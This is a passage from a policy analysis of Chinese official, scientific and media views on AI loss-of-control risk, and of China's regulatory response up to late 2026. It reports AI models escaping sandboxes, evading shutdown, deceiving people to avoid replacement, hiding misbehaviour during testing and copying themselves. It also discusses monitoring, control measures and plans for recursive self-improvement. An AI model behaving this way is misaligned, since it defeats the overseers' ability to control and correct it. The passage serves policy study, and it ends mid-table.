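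So the doctrine did not prevent a pause. Officials stopped approving new reactors, although nuclear power was a productive force that Deng had praised by name in 1978, and they did not need to revise Marxist theory to do it. But the pause was short, work continued on reactors already under construction, and China could generate the missing electricity from coal. China also lost little ground to other countries, since they were slowing their nuclear programmes too. Pausing AI would set China back much more if its rivals did not pause as well.

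### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called *CCR5*. Edits made to embryos can pass to later generations, and there were safer ways to protect the girls from infection.

The website of *People's Daily* at first called the births a historic breakthrough for China in using gene editing to prevent disease, but it soon deleted the article. More than a hundred Chinese scientists had signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and on 29 November, only days after the article appeared, Xu Nanping, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that He Jiankui had openly breached the ethical "bottom line".

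In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. By then a third gene-edited child had been born. The court had to use a law on medical licences because the rule he had most clearly broken, a 2003 guideline on embryo research, carried no criminal penalty.

The state filled that gap over several years. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. In March 2022 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology. The opinions require "ethics first", meaning that researchers should consider ethics before and throughout their work, and list AI, the life sciences and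 medicine as priorities for new rules.

He Jiankui's case therefore affected AI policy directly. The Party responded to a scandal about embryos by building a general system of ethics review. The 2022 opinions have more political weight than a ministry's guidance because a central Party office issued them jointly with the government. In them, the Party and government ask researchers to control risk but do not warn about human survival.

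Chinese scientists can still edit genes in the laboratory and develop treatments that make genetic changes patients will not pass on to their children. The ban covers one use that very few people wanted and hardly anyone saw as a source of national strength.

### How far do the precedents apply to AI?

| Danger | What convinced leaders | What they restricted | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | In Moscow, scientists' reports and the 1955 test | China promised no first use in 1964 and signed the test ban treaty in 1996 | The weapons themselves |
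| Air pollution | Smog that people could see and measure | Emissions | New coal power |
| Reactor accidents | Meltdowns in Japan | New approvals for 19 months; inland plants for much longer | Reactors already under construction |
| Gene-edited babies | The birth of the twins | Implanting edited embryos | Other gene editing |

In these four cases, China placed tighter restrictions on technologies that mattered less to national power. It made implanting edited embryos a crime, paused nuclear reactors, cleaned up coal power while building more of it, and built nuclear weapons while calling for their abolition. Four cases that also differ in other ways can't support a confident prediction. But AI is clearly closer to coal and nuclear weapons than to embryo editing, because Xi has called AI a strategic technology and no Chinese leader has described embryo editing as a path to national rejuvenation.

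If AI policy follows the same pattern, China will forbid a few uses that no powerful group depends on and require safeguards on the rest, like the filters on coal plants, while the most capable systems keep growing. Filters are a reasonable answer to smog because they make a coal plant less harmful, but similar safeguards would be much less useful against an AI system that could remove them.

The bomb is in one respect the most encouraging precedent, because Soviet leaders came to fear nuclear war without having been through one. Scientists and a test had shown them enough of the danger. The equivalent for AI would be laboratory experiments like those Zhou cites, in which models tended to evade shutdown. But the 1955 test left visible destruction around its site, whereas a sceptical official can dismiss a laboratory result about AI as an artefact of how researchers set up the experiment.

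Khrushchev's example also suggests that a country may find it easier to admit such a danger once it has the technology itself. Three months after the Soviet Union had a working hydrogen bomb, he said nuclear war was unthinkable, and nobody could accuse him of making excuses for Soviet weakness. Mao had no bomb when he spoke in 1957, and he had reason to play down his enemies' weapons. China is now close to the American frontier in AI, so its leaders are nearer to Khrushchev's position than to Mao's.

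With air pollution and gene editing in China, by contrast, experts had warned of both dangers, but the state acted firmly only after people had been harmed or exposed to harm. A late response is tolerable when the government can still clean the air or imprison the scientist. It would not work for an AI system that permanently escaped human control, because the disaster might be the first convincing evidence of the danger.

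Fukushima is the exception, because China stopped to check its own reactors after an accident in another country. Chinese leaders could have done the same with AI after OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, but the government announced no suspension of work on advanced models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes and the OpenAI models killed nobody.

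## Who can voice existential concern in China, and what stays unsaid?

Khrushchev learned how dangerous the hydrogen bomb was from the physicist who ran the Soviet bomb programme. Chinese leaders also consult scientists about AI. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018, three years before he published his warning about a catastrophic intelligence explosion.

Senior scientists can say in public that AI might wipe out humanity, and some have said it in the Party's own press. Far fewer say that AI development should therefore slow down, and no senior leader has publicly called for this.

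### Scientists who advise the state

| Scientist | Post | Danger he describes | Remedy he favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory; member of a national advisory committee on AI | A self-improving system that causes a catastrophe | Restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their goals |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Machines that learn almost everything and run thousands of times faster than people | A pause in 2023; since then, faster work on defences |
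| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety research that falls behind capability | Equal progress in both |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua University's AI institute | People lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves | Restrict and regulate such machines |
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua; winner of the Turing Award | Models clever enough to deceive people | Tests before release, backed by a legal agreement |
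| Xue Lan | Counsellor to the State Council; dean of Tsinghua's institute for AI governance | Companies may not know when a model will cross its limits | Continuous checks on how models behave |

Huang Tiejun was one of Gao's co-authors on the 2021 paper. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, in the newsletter Logogram, describes the paper's three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Western researchers had published similar lists. The paper is muddled about consciousness, which it treats both as a human-like way of learning that AI ought to have and as the quality that would let AI evade control. It also suggests using evolutionary algorithms to give a machine human values, but then states that this would be extremely difficult and that only copying a whole human brain would work.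 The paper is good evidence that senior Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophe before ChatGPT existed, though weaker evidence that they knew what to do about it.

Huang has long been both enthusiastic and worried about superintelligence. In 2015 he wrote that a machine "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people are, though he couldn't tell whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2023 he signed an American open letter that asked laboratories to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was saying that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. (The Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun*, is literally "spear-shield".) Logogram points out, however, that the academy he chairs has produced little safety research.

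Zhou Bowen has put more of his laboratory's resources behind his warnings. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he leads, does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. His "AI-45° Law" holds that progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. This states the goal clearly but is hard to apply, because nobody has a scale on which a unit of safety equals a unit of capability.

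Zhang Bo doubts that the two can rise together. He has said that if people want intelligent machines, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom. If he is right, AI cannot follow Zhou Bowen's line indefinitely, and Wang Weiguang is wrong that humanity can control whatever it creates. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, as Chinese critics say Amodei does.

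Andrew Yao has worked mostly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which he founded in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of a Tsinghua institute. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The participants included Xue Lan and Li Hang, then head of research at the technology company ByteDance, according to Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

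The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, concentrated on people who might use AI for cyberattacks or to design pathogens. Participants treated loss of control as a later risk. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would delay the release of dangerous models and to write them into a legal compact, arguing that voluntary promises are not enough. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the whole statement on its website in Chinese. Chinese and foreign scientists drafted it together, so the text doesn't show what the Chinese participants would have written alone. But a leading state university evidently saw no harm in publishing a call for compulsory delays.

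Yao also spoke for himself in June 2025, when he called for attention to "existential risks" and warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The quotation is in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI looked for encouraging statements and left out discouraging ones, so its list shows what Chinese scientists can say but not what most of them think.

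These scientists agree that advanced AI could escape control but disagree, mainly, about whether that is a reason to slow down. By December 2026, most of those who had taken a position opposed a slowdown. Xue spoke at the Hong Kong forum where Gao called development "paramount". He said that recursive self-improvement had already begun but that he preferred constant monitoring of models to a slowdown, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported. According to Free Press Journal, Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. That is a fair objection to letting Amodei set the pace, but companies in the market also have vested interests.

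### Zeng Yi's interview

Zeng Yi is the clearest exception. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* published an interview with him by Peng Fei, one of its staff commentators. Zeng runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing and was then also a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng opened with an October 2025 declaration in which scientists and public figures around the world called for a halt to work on superintelligence. Peng then asked Zeng why they were worried.

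Peng next put the Party's usual optimism to Zeng. Every great technological revolution had changed society, Peng said, and people had always ended up enjoying the benefits and avoiding the harm as the technology matured and governance caught up. He asked why superintelligence should be different. Zeng answered that superintelligence can't be compared with any technological tool in history, because it may think for itself and surpass human intelligence. He called failed alignment and loss of control the central risks, and said that if a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a disaster.

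Zeng's answer avoids attacking the doctrine. He doesn't dispute that technology has driven history forward, only that superintelligence belongs with the tools that did so. A Marxist can therefore accept his argument and still believe what Marx wrote about earlier technologies such as the steam engine.

Zeng also used most of the official formulas that leave room for safety language. He invoked "bottom-line thinking" to argue for preparing before any harm occurs. Near the end of the interview, he praised China for promoting a shared future for mankind, for coordinating development and security, and for its Global AI Governance Initiative. In the next sentence he called for slowing down a little, so the interview's boldest claim reads as if it followed from official policy.

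Zeng added the premise that safety comes before development, which the formulas don't contain. He said safety must be the "first principle" of superintelligence, and that developers must not lower safeguards even when those safeguards reduce a model's abilities.

Zeng did not say who should slow down. Peng had just complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor, and Zeng said that advanced countries had a special duty not to develop superintelligence blindly while there were no rules. A loyal reader could take the advice as meant for Americans. Zeng did not exempt China, but he also did not name a Chinese company or programme that should wait.

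Although the interview appeared in the Party's main newspaper, Zeng's answers carry no more authority than any other scholar's signed article. It ran on page 7, People's Daily Online filed it under opinion, and Peng only asked questions. Still, its publication shows that the newspaper's editors thought a named scientist could tell readers that humanity was in danger and that a slower pace was worth it. Ten months later, *Qiushi* also warned about human survival but did not repeat the case for a slower pace.

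The English version is evidence against the suspicion that the interview was meant to reassure foreigners. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published on 12 February, contains excerpts and a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's. The excerpts leave out Zeng's account of research in which models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. They also leave out "bottom-line thinking" and his statement that loss of control was a central risk. The cuts may have been only for length, but Chinese readers got the more alarming version.

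Zeng said much the same thing to the UN Security Council in July 2023, warning that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. He repeated this at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. Guancha, a nationalist news site, put the word "extinction" in its headline. By then Zeng held a named chair at Renmin University, so the interview had not visibly hurt his career.

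Less prominent academics have used the same official frame. In a 2024 paper on existential risk from AI, Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University wrote that people think AI could lead to human extinction, and recommended coordinating development and security. Their paper appeared in a journal run by a research institute of a state-owned defence electronics company.

### What Chinese readers learn of Western warnings

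Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an American audience in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about an AI doomsday. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported the remark beneath an account of Amodei's essay on the dangers of frontier AI. The site's coverage of that essay is a small counterexample to Huang's claim.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) provides better evidence. Written by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, it draws on 61 articles and discussions from mainland Chinese media about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years.

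| Essay | Chinese sources found | Main theme |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | America should keep its lead through a project like the one that built the atomic bomb |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | States may deter each other from building superintelligence |
| *AI 2027* | More than 20 | A race between America and China |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | More than 20 | Amodei's survey of the dangers of powerful AI |

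The author recorded whether each source took a position on Amodei's essay and whether it mentioned competition between the United States and China. About 85 percent summarised the essay without taking a position. The author thinks that coverage of the essay reached more than a million readers in total, as did coverage of *AI 2027*. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, one user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

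Chinese editors mostly kept the essays' warnings about the danger from AI, but they cut other material. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned rivalry with America, although it is central to all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Another translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". These versions hid the writer's fear of what the Party might do with AI, but kept the warning that the technology might end human civilisation.

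The author suspects self-censorship, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some outlets did discuss the passages about China. Another possible explanation is that readers of technology news care more about new models than about geopolitics. The figures fit either explanation. Sixty percent of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned the American–Chinese rivalry, compared with 18 percent of those on Amodei's essay, but *AI 2027* is a story about that rivalry and is hard to summarise without it. Comparing the Chinese coverage with American summaries of the same essays would help, since those presumably leave things out too. The method also misses any articles that censors deleted before the author searched for them.

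State outlets paid less attention to the four essays, but after the summer's accidents they covered American warnings in detail. On 1 October 2026 *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, asked whether AI development needed to slow down. It reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent. It quoted Jensen Huang, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun on the other side, and concluded that it was unwise either to neglect safety or to worry too much about it. People's Daily Online carried the article the same day.

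That is a balanced account of an American argument. It quotes no Chinese scientists or companies, although Zeng had argued for a slower pace in *People's Daily* that January and could have represented one side.

Other Chinese writers judge the warning separately from the person giving it. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported that Zhu Youping, a researcher at the government's State Information Center, saw "real safety anxiety" in the American call for a slowdown, mixed with obvious commercial motives. She Zongming made a similar point in a column for the technology site DoNews. He compared superintelligence to the secret manual in a well-known martial arts novel. The manual gives its readers great power but can also destroy them, and a master whom everyone respects locks it away. She Zongming thought the fear of superintelligence was well founded, but he did not think Amodei, who sells AI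 for a living, was like that master.

### Company leaders and self-improving AI

On 17 September 2026, a reporter asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, about the American call to slow down. Xu said American companies have so much computing power that perhaps they can perceive a kind of risk that Chinese companies cannot. He concluded that Chinese developers "may need to speed up" until they could feel the risks too, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*.

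Xu is right that people learn about a danger partly by working close to it, but that learning is of little use if the first failure is permanent. Huawei sells most of the Chinese-made equipment for training AI, so faster development would help its sales. Chinese companies have already encountered some of this risk: Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a testing sandbox in August.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has come closer to admitting a problem with his own products. He co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But this is an engineer's caution about unreliable software rather than a warning about human survival.

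Chinese companies speak much more freely about AI that improves itself, and usually present it as a goal. On the day Xu spoke, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement. At first, an AI system carries out improvements that engineers designed. Next it chooses how to improve itself, then what new information it needs and how to adapt after its release. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods AI uses to improve. The researchers gave no dates. They asked for verified testing of each update before anyone uses it, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

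Two of those institutions have links to the warnings. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai laboratory, and ByteDance's head of research attended the Beijing meeting where participants drew a red line at self-improvement without human approval. The plan aims for improvement without human intervention. People might still approve the tests, which could arguably keep the plan within that line, but the further it succeeds, the less the people who approve an update will understand about it.

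Zhipu, now called Z.ai, plans to spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and its self-training system. It announced this on 13 September, one day after Amodei's essay.

One explanation, based on jacquesthibs's impression, is that many people in these companies expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. Someone who expects only a very capable assistant has no reason to fear that it will surpass its makers. This fits the way the companies talk, but so does the simpler explanation that frightening investors is bad for business. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money while warning about extinction, so fear of scaring investors can't be the full explanation.

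### Warnings without a slowdown

Li Qiang, China's premier, came fairly close to Zeng's diagnosis in June 2026 when he told a conference in Dalian that people could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Xi was about as direct in Shanghai the following month, asking for measures "to forestall loss of control" in the official English text that MIRI quotes. That wording is more explicit than his better-known line about human control.

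Both men wanted governance to move faster, but neither asked for AI development to slow down. Ding Xuexiang had gone a little further at Davos in 2025, when he criticised "reckless competition among countries" over AI. A listener could infer that those countries should ease off, but Ding asked for rules under the United Nations.

China has no public campaign to pause AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an open letter asking the American government for rules to slow AI development, according to a *New York Times* report that Cowhig reproduces. Nobody has published a comparable letter from employees of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Huang Tiejun and Zeng signed foreign letters as individuals. The lack of a Chinese campaign is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the Party discourages independent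 campaigns on almost every subject, even when it agrees with the campaigners.

No known Chinese text says that the Party could lose control of AI. Writers say that "humanity" or "people" could lose control, or that American companies already have. The distinction seems a little absurd, since an AI system that escaped all human control would also have escaped the Party's. But it lets writers leave that conclusion to the reader without accusing anyone.

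### A dissent on growth

Disagreement about technology can go quite far in China if it stays away from the Party's competence. Zhou Tianyong, an economist born in 1958, was deputy director of the research office of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, from 2005 to 2010. On 3 September 2026 he published an essay on his own public account against relying on AI to revive China's growth. James Farquharson translated it for the newsletter Sinification. Zhou reasons roughly as follows:

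1. Machinery and electricity made mass production possible. AI mainly cuts its cost, by replacing workers, equipment and premises.
2. The money that companies save was somebody's wages, rent or return on capital, and the gains go mostly to the owners of the technology.
3. AI therefore supports growth only if it creates more income than it destroys. Otherwise productivity can rise while the economy shrinks, because people can't afford what it produces.
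4. Redistribution could fix this, but owners won't share willingly, government budgets are already stretched, and reform could take decades.
5. China should instead remove restrictions on labour, capital and land, for example by giving farmers land rights that they can trade.

The third step is the strongest, and it contradicts much of what officials write about new quality productive forces. The first is probably the weakest, because cheaper production also lowers prices, and earlier machines replaced many workers too.

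Zhou's essay is in one way bolder than Zeng's interview. Zhou questions whether the present strategy will work and asks the state to give up some control over the economy, whereas Zeng questions a technology that doesn't exist yet. But both men criticise the Party's means and leave the goals to the Party. Zhou accepts the goal of growth and offers another way to reach it, while Zeng offers a safer way to pursue development.

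Zeng published in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, while Zhou published on his own account. Perhaps editors find it easier to print a warning about a distant superintelligence than one about this decade's economic plan. But two cases aren't enough to show that, and Zhou may never have offered his essay to the newspaper.

### Censorship, self-censorship or disbelief?

A Chinese newspaper may not mention the risk of losing control of AI because officials forbid the topic, because its writers fear trouble, or because they don't believe the risk is real. The omission looks the same in each case, so evidence of the reason has to come from elsewhere.

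| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Deleted articles, blocked essays, leaked orders to editors | The four Western essays are freely accessible, and official outlets print the word "extinction" |
| Self-censorship | Outlets differ in what they cut; people say more abroad or in private | Outlets differ over the Party and American rivalry; Zeng says the same about extinction everywhere |
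| Disbelief | Anonymous surveys show little worry; laboratories spend little on safety even where they are free to | Xu says Chinese firms may not feel the risk; Huang Tiejun's academy does little safety research, Zhou Bowen's laboratory much more |

Chinese experts discuss extinction risk from AI fairly openly but leave out the Party, and self-censorship explains that omission quite well. Logogram argues that they avoid contradicting settled policy but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet made up its mind. The leadership had not yet decided its position on superintelligence when Zeng gave his interview. The question of a slowdown is less open now that the foreign ministry and state media have attacked the American proposal, so scientists who publicly oppose a slowdown may be expressing their own view or the safe one.

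Gao's record shows how hard it is to tell. Since his 2021 warning he may have become less worried, he may think that restricting a few dangerous systems is enough, or he may be saying what a state adviser is expected to say while America is asking China to slow down. His private advice to the leadership would settle the question, but it goes through restricted channels that outsiders can't read.

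Researchers could use press coverage of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to test, without secret papers, whether Chinese outlets' silence about AI danger comes from disbelief. They could count the mainland outlets that reported that the model got past the sandbox, compare that with coverage of the OpenAI models' escape a month earlier, and check whether any articles about Kimi have since disappeared. If the outlets that covered OpenAI's accident in detail ignored Moonshot's, disbelief would be a poor explanation, because they had already told their readers that the danger was real.

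## Has the safety language changed what the state requires of AI developers?

Chinese officials' stated concern about losing control of AI has so far had little effect on what a company must do before it releases a model. A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it at length for forbidden content, with political content at the top of the list. No binding rule requires the developer to test whether the model can escape, copy itself or deceive the people who run it. There is also no public record of a regulator making a Chinese developer delay or withhold a model because of such a danger.

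### Carnegie and the China Media Project

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argue in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that official concern about loss of control is growing. Their main evidence is the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which names the risk and proposes remedies. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers install "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor who wrote one of the expert explainers, thought the new edition had brought existential risks into policy.

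Sheehan and Singer argue that the framework is more than diplomacy. They point out that its publishers released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and that the first edition had already led to Chinese technical standards.

In the summer of 2025, Alex Colville argued the opposite, writing for the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language. He was answering the two men's earlier work, including an article in which Singer found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and foreign developers. Singer had relied on a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville objected that the national standard these companies have to meet, which ten of them had helped to write, better shows what they mean by "AI safety". Its list of risks begins with violations of "core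 socialist values".

Colville also examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to produce, which treat the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. He then tried similar questions on approved chatbots. When he asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's model suggested some. Zhipu's model also responded that Taiwan had no "democratization process". Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites several other studies with similar results.

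This is strong evidence that political rules shape Chinese products, but much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a government can want both a chatbot that avoids discussing Taiwan and an agent that obeys a shutdown command.

Sheehan and Singer accept much of Colville's argument. They write that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and probably will remain so, and that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. The strongest objection to their position is that their main evidence is guidance no one is required to follow. They answer that China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the current rules but disagree about how they will change.

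A year later, observers still disagreed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* said that the authorities remained focused on information security and content, and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker thought AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind" about it.

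### Filing, and the standard behind it

Since August 2023, companies have had to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China if those services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes general chatbots. The requirement applies to the service, not the underlying model. Filing is closer to licensing than to simple notification. Provincial officials review the service first, then national officials, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a podcast about its host's visit in July 2026.

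The tests come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The agency classes it as "recommended", so it is not compulsory by itself. But it was written partly to support filing, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, warns in its introduction that it is unclear how far the state can enforce the stricter measures when competition is fierce and new models appear so quickly.

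The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy | 20 |
| Needs of specific services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

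None of the 31 concerns loss of control.

A developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it every month. At least 90 percent of the answers that testers sample must be free of all the listed risks. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The second set is presumably there because companies might otherwise make their chatbots refuse all political questions out of caution.

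The table's minimums add up to 1,130 questions, including 400 on core socialist values and 450 on discrimination. Developers can choose the subjects of the other 870. So the standard is broader than Colville's article suggests. He contrasts its questions with ordinary safety tests about suicide or radicalisation, but the list includes extremism and harm to people's health. He is right that the political risks come first, and his sample questions suggest that officials define some of the other risks politically too.

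Two of the standard's other requirements come closest to addressing loss of control. Developers must check regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and they must keep the environment where they train a model separate from the one that serves users. The stated purpose of this separation is to prevent data leaks and improper access. It might also make it harder for a model to escape, but the standard does not require anyone to test whether it would.

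The drafters had relevant expertise. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and RealAI took part, and RealAI's chief scientist, Zhang Bo, doubts that people can make intelligent machines obey completely. Two of the named drafters, Yang Min and Pan Xudong, appear to be the Fudan University researchers who reported in December 2024 that existing AI systems could copy themselves. A fair explanation for the gap is that the standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document and deals with what chatbots tell the public.

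Adding a 32nd risk to the list would not close the gap. A 90 percent pass rate may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers, but a model that tried to escape in one run out of ten would be extremely dangerous. A short test might miss a model that tried in one run out of a thousand.

### Promises, plans and an association

The December 2024 pledge is voluntary. Its signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, proposed a system for testing models during development that includes *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists such promises among the measures that Chinese developers have begun to adapt from abroad. No outside body is known to check whether the companies keep their promises.

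Five of ten developers publish safety evaluations, according to the podcast Cognitive Revolution. Chinese companies that signed a separate set of international commitments in Seoul have not published the risk frameworks they promised. The podcast's host guesses that companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own. Asia Society's finding that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation supports this guess. If he is right, the companies would probably test for escape when a regulator told them to, but many would not do so before then. The lack of an official test would therefore matter more in China than in a country where companies expect to set their own rules.

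The planned standards come mainly from TC260, a committee under the internet regulator. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, it published a draft outline of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by that October. Ten days after the second framework appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its purpose and the scale of its use. Grading by intelligence could matter because it would give regulators a reason to put heavier duties on a very capable model before it had harmed anyone.

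This record supports Sheehan and Singer's claim that Chinese guidance turns into rules, but labelling helps officials control information, which they already wanted to do. The same committee has moved more slowly on loss of control. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, reported that new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. Issue #24 described a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because the think tank's experts considered it unlikely in the near term.

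By 2026, TC260 had set up a working group for AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks and agent safety to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies do not have to pass that benchmark, but a test has to exist before regulators can require it.

The China AI Safety and Development Association also presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins. The association opened in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris, and aims to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Its Chinese name, which means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development before safety.

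The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The association does not test models and has no power over developers, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Several of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. Some of these tests are for answers that harm China's image, and others are for whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

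In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned of losing control of AI through recursive self-improvement. People with this concern can evidently speak to the leadership, but they have no authority to inspect AI companies.

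### Rules for agents

In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, the first government policy to call for anything like the ability to stop a runaway system. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards, according to a Reuters report in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines use "loss of control" broadly, but that matters less here than in a statement of principle, because a working way to block an agent is useful whatever made it misbehave.

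Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) cites these "emerging safeguards on agentic AI" as evidence that regulators are using tools built for information control for other purposes. The details are still modest, and the guidelines have no known pass mark or penalty of their own. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a TC260 report on agents deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

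China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could settle much of the argument between Carnegie and Colville. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside the sandboxes. This closely matches what OpenAI's models did in July. If the standard makes developers test for such behaviour, Sheehan and Singer will have the example of a binding rule that they now lack. If it covers only leaks and misused tools, Colville's description of Chinese AI safety will still be more accurate.

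China has no general AI law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. A model law from scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create an AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Proposals from other leading legal scholars mention extreme risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but Concordia AI found that the new clause gave developers no new legal duties.

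| Measure | Status | Who checks compliance | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of public AI services, 2023 | Binding | Provincial and national internet regulators | No |
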